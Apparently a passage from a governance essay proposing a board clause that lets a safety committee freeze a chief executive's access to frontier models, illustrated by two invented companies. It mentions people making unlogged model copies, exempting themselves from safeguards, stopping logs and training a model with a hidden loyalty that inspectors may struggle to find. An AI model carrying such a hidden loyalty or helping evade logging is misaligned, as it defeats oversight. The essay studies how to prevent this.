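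A leader on leave could still make phone calls and vote any shares they hold. Altman's allies organized his return without using OpenAI's systems. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace the directors, which may be what happened at Automattic. Such a founder could sign a standstill agreement, a promise not to replace any directors while the leave lasts. Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem, because its founders' special share carries no vote on the directors whom the trust elects. An unanswered objection is that founders with full control elsewhere have little reason to sign, and those least likely to sign may be the ones who most need restraining.

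The choice of investigator matters as much as the timing. Critics could question the independence of the inquiries at both Market Basket and OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a supervisor's independence by who pays the supervisor and who can dismiss them. A board could apply their test by choosing an investigator before any dispute, paying the fee into a separate account and giving up the right to end the inquiry early.

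They also want whoever judges a company's answers to attach a name, a date and a reason to each judgment. For a board, this would mean writing down its reasons on the day it acts. The chief executive would get the full version, and the staff would get a shorter one without anything that could identify a witness. Reasons recorded that day are more credible than details that emerge in a lawsuit two and a half years later, because nobody can suspect the directors of improving them in the meantime.

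### Judging the directors afterward

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane consider when a state may attack another to prevent a harm that is not yet imminent. They reject both a complete ban and letting each state decide for itself. Under their proposal, a state that wants to use preventive force would have to present its evidence to an international body beforehand, let impartial investigators examine the case afterward, and accept penalties if they found the action unjustified. A government that expects to be penalized for a false alarm has more reason to check its evidence, and other states can judge that evidence partly by the government's willingness to accept the risk.

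If a company adopted the scheme, its directors would agree in advance that an outside panel will review any suspension within a year and publish its findings. The panel could order compensation for a wrongly suspended chief executive or require a director to resign. Suspicious employees would have some reason to wait for the facts, because they would know the directors had risked their own seats.

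Directors are often slow to act against a chief executive, unlike governments, which have often been too ready to go to war. Nvidia's directors moved against Jensen Huang in November 2026 only after newspapers had reported on his relationships. Penalties for a mistaken suspension could make boards slower still. A company can limit the penalties to dishonesty and recklessness, so that a director who made a reasonable mistake would keep their seat. It should also have the panel review decisions not to act, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors, because otherwise doing nothing is always the safe choice for a director.

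The panel can judge whether the directors had the evidence they cited, but often not whether the suspension prevented anything, because it can't find out what the chief executive would have done. Inspectors can search a model for a hidden loyalty after a suspension, just as they can search for the weapons that supposedly justified an invasion, though a well-hidden loyalty may be hard to find.

### A sample clause (illustration only)

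The following clause combines the proposals for a company whose safety committee does not report to the chief executive. No company has adopted it, and a real version would need legal advice. "Covered model" means any of the company's most capable models.

1. *Forbidden acts.* Without the safety committee's prior written approval, the chief executive must not (a) use or order an unlogged copy of a covered model, (b) exempt anyone from a covered model's safeguards, (c) have a model trained to serve one person's private interests, or (d) stop directors or auditors from seeing the logs. An order given through someone else counts.
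2. *Freeze.* If the committee receives a specific report of a forbidden act, and a system record or a second witness supports it, the committee must suspend the chief executive's access to covered models within 24 hours and preserve the logs. It need not give notice first.
3. *Leave.* If the outside investigator finds specific facts that support a reasonable suspicion, the board must place the chief executive on paid leave for 21 days. The board must supply dated written reasons within 24 hours and hear a reply within seven days. The chief executive may not vote on any of these steps.
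4. *Outcome.* The investigator must report before the leave ends. If the chief executive more likely than not committed a forbidden act knowingly, the board may remove the chief executive on that ground. If not, the leave and the freeze end automatically.
5. *Other conduct.* If serious conduct outside the list weakens the board's oversight, the board may use sections 2 and 3, but it may not treat that conduct as a ground for removal under section 4.
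6. *Review.* Within a year, a panel chosen before the dispute must publish its view of whether the directors had the evidence they cited, including any evidence on which they declined to act. A director who knowingly relied on false evidence must resign.

The board would keep its ordinary legal power to dismiss the chief executive for any reason. The clause would also require the board to act in certain situations, and let staff check whether it followed its own rules.

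### Two invented cases

Halden, an invented company, has adopted the clause. One night its security system records that the chief executive's account has made an unlogged copy of the best model and exempted only the chief executive from the model's safeguards. An engineer reports this in the morning. The committee has approved neither change, so it freezes the account that afternoon. The next day the investigator finds a signed message from the chief executive that reads "keep this one off the books", and a deputy confirms receiving it. The board then places the chief executive on leave under the clause.

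The chief executive replies that the copy was for secret government work. That may be true, but the committee could have approved such work in private, and nobody asked it to. By the twenty-first day the investigator has established two forbidden acts, and the board may remove the chief executive. Without alleging a plot, it can tell the staff that on a certain date their leader made an unlogged copy of the model and lifted its safeguards for personal use, without the required approval. Many employees might still want the chief executive back, as some at Nvidia wanted Huang back after he resigned in November 2026, but they would know what the incident was.

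At Merrow, another invented company, the logs for one copy of the best model stop for forty minutes on a Sunday. The instruction to stop them came from the account of the chief executive's assistant. Merrow is in secret merger talks, and the assistant says the chief executive had asked to "keep the merger files out of the system". "The system" could mean the model's logs or the shared document store. The head of sales, who wants to be chief executive, reports the gap.

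The system record supports the report, so the committee must freeze the chief executive's access. The investigator must then decide whether one unclear sentence supports a reasonable suspicion that the chief executive ordered the gap. Competent investigators could disagree, just as the judges in the 2016 survey disagreed widely about how much certainty that standard requires.

If the investigator finds reasonable suspicion, the chief executive goes on leave during the talks, and the other company may walk away. Engineers might then recover half of the missing instructions from a backup and find that all of them concern the merger. The evidence would fall short of the "more likely than not" standard, and the chief executive would return after three weeks to a company that may have lost its deal. If the investigator finds no reasonable suspicion, the talks continue and the freeze ends. But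 a guilty chief executive would then know that someone was watching, and nobody would ever see the other half of the instructions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules only move discretion into defining and checking the trigger. At Merrow, the investigator has to decide what one remark meant. That is still a smaller question than whether the chief executive can be trusted with powerful AI, and if the investigator gets it wrong, an innocent leader loses three weeks and perhaps a merger, but not the job. The review panel should not punish the head of sales for being ambitious, because the report was accurate. Merrow could avoid the same dispute next time by requiring anyone who wants logging restricted to make the request themselves, in writing.
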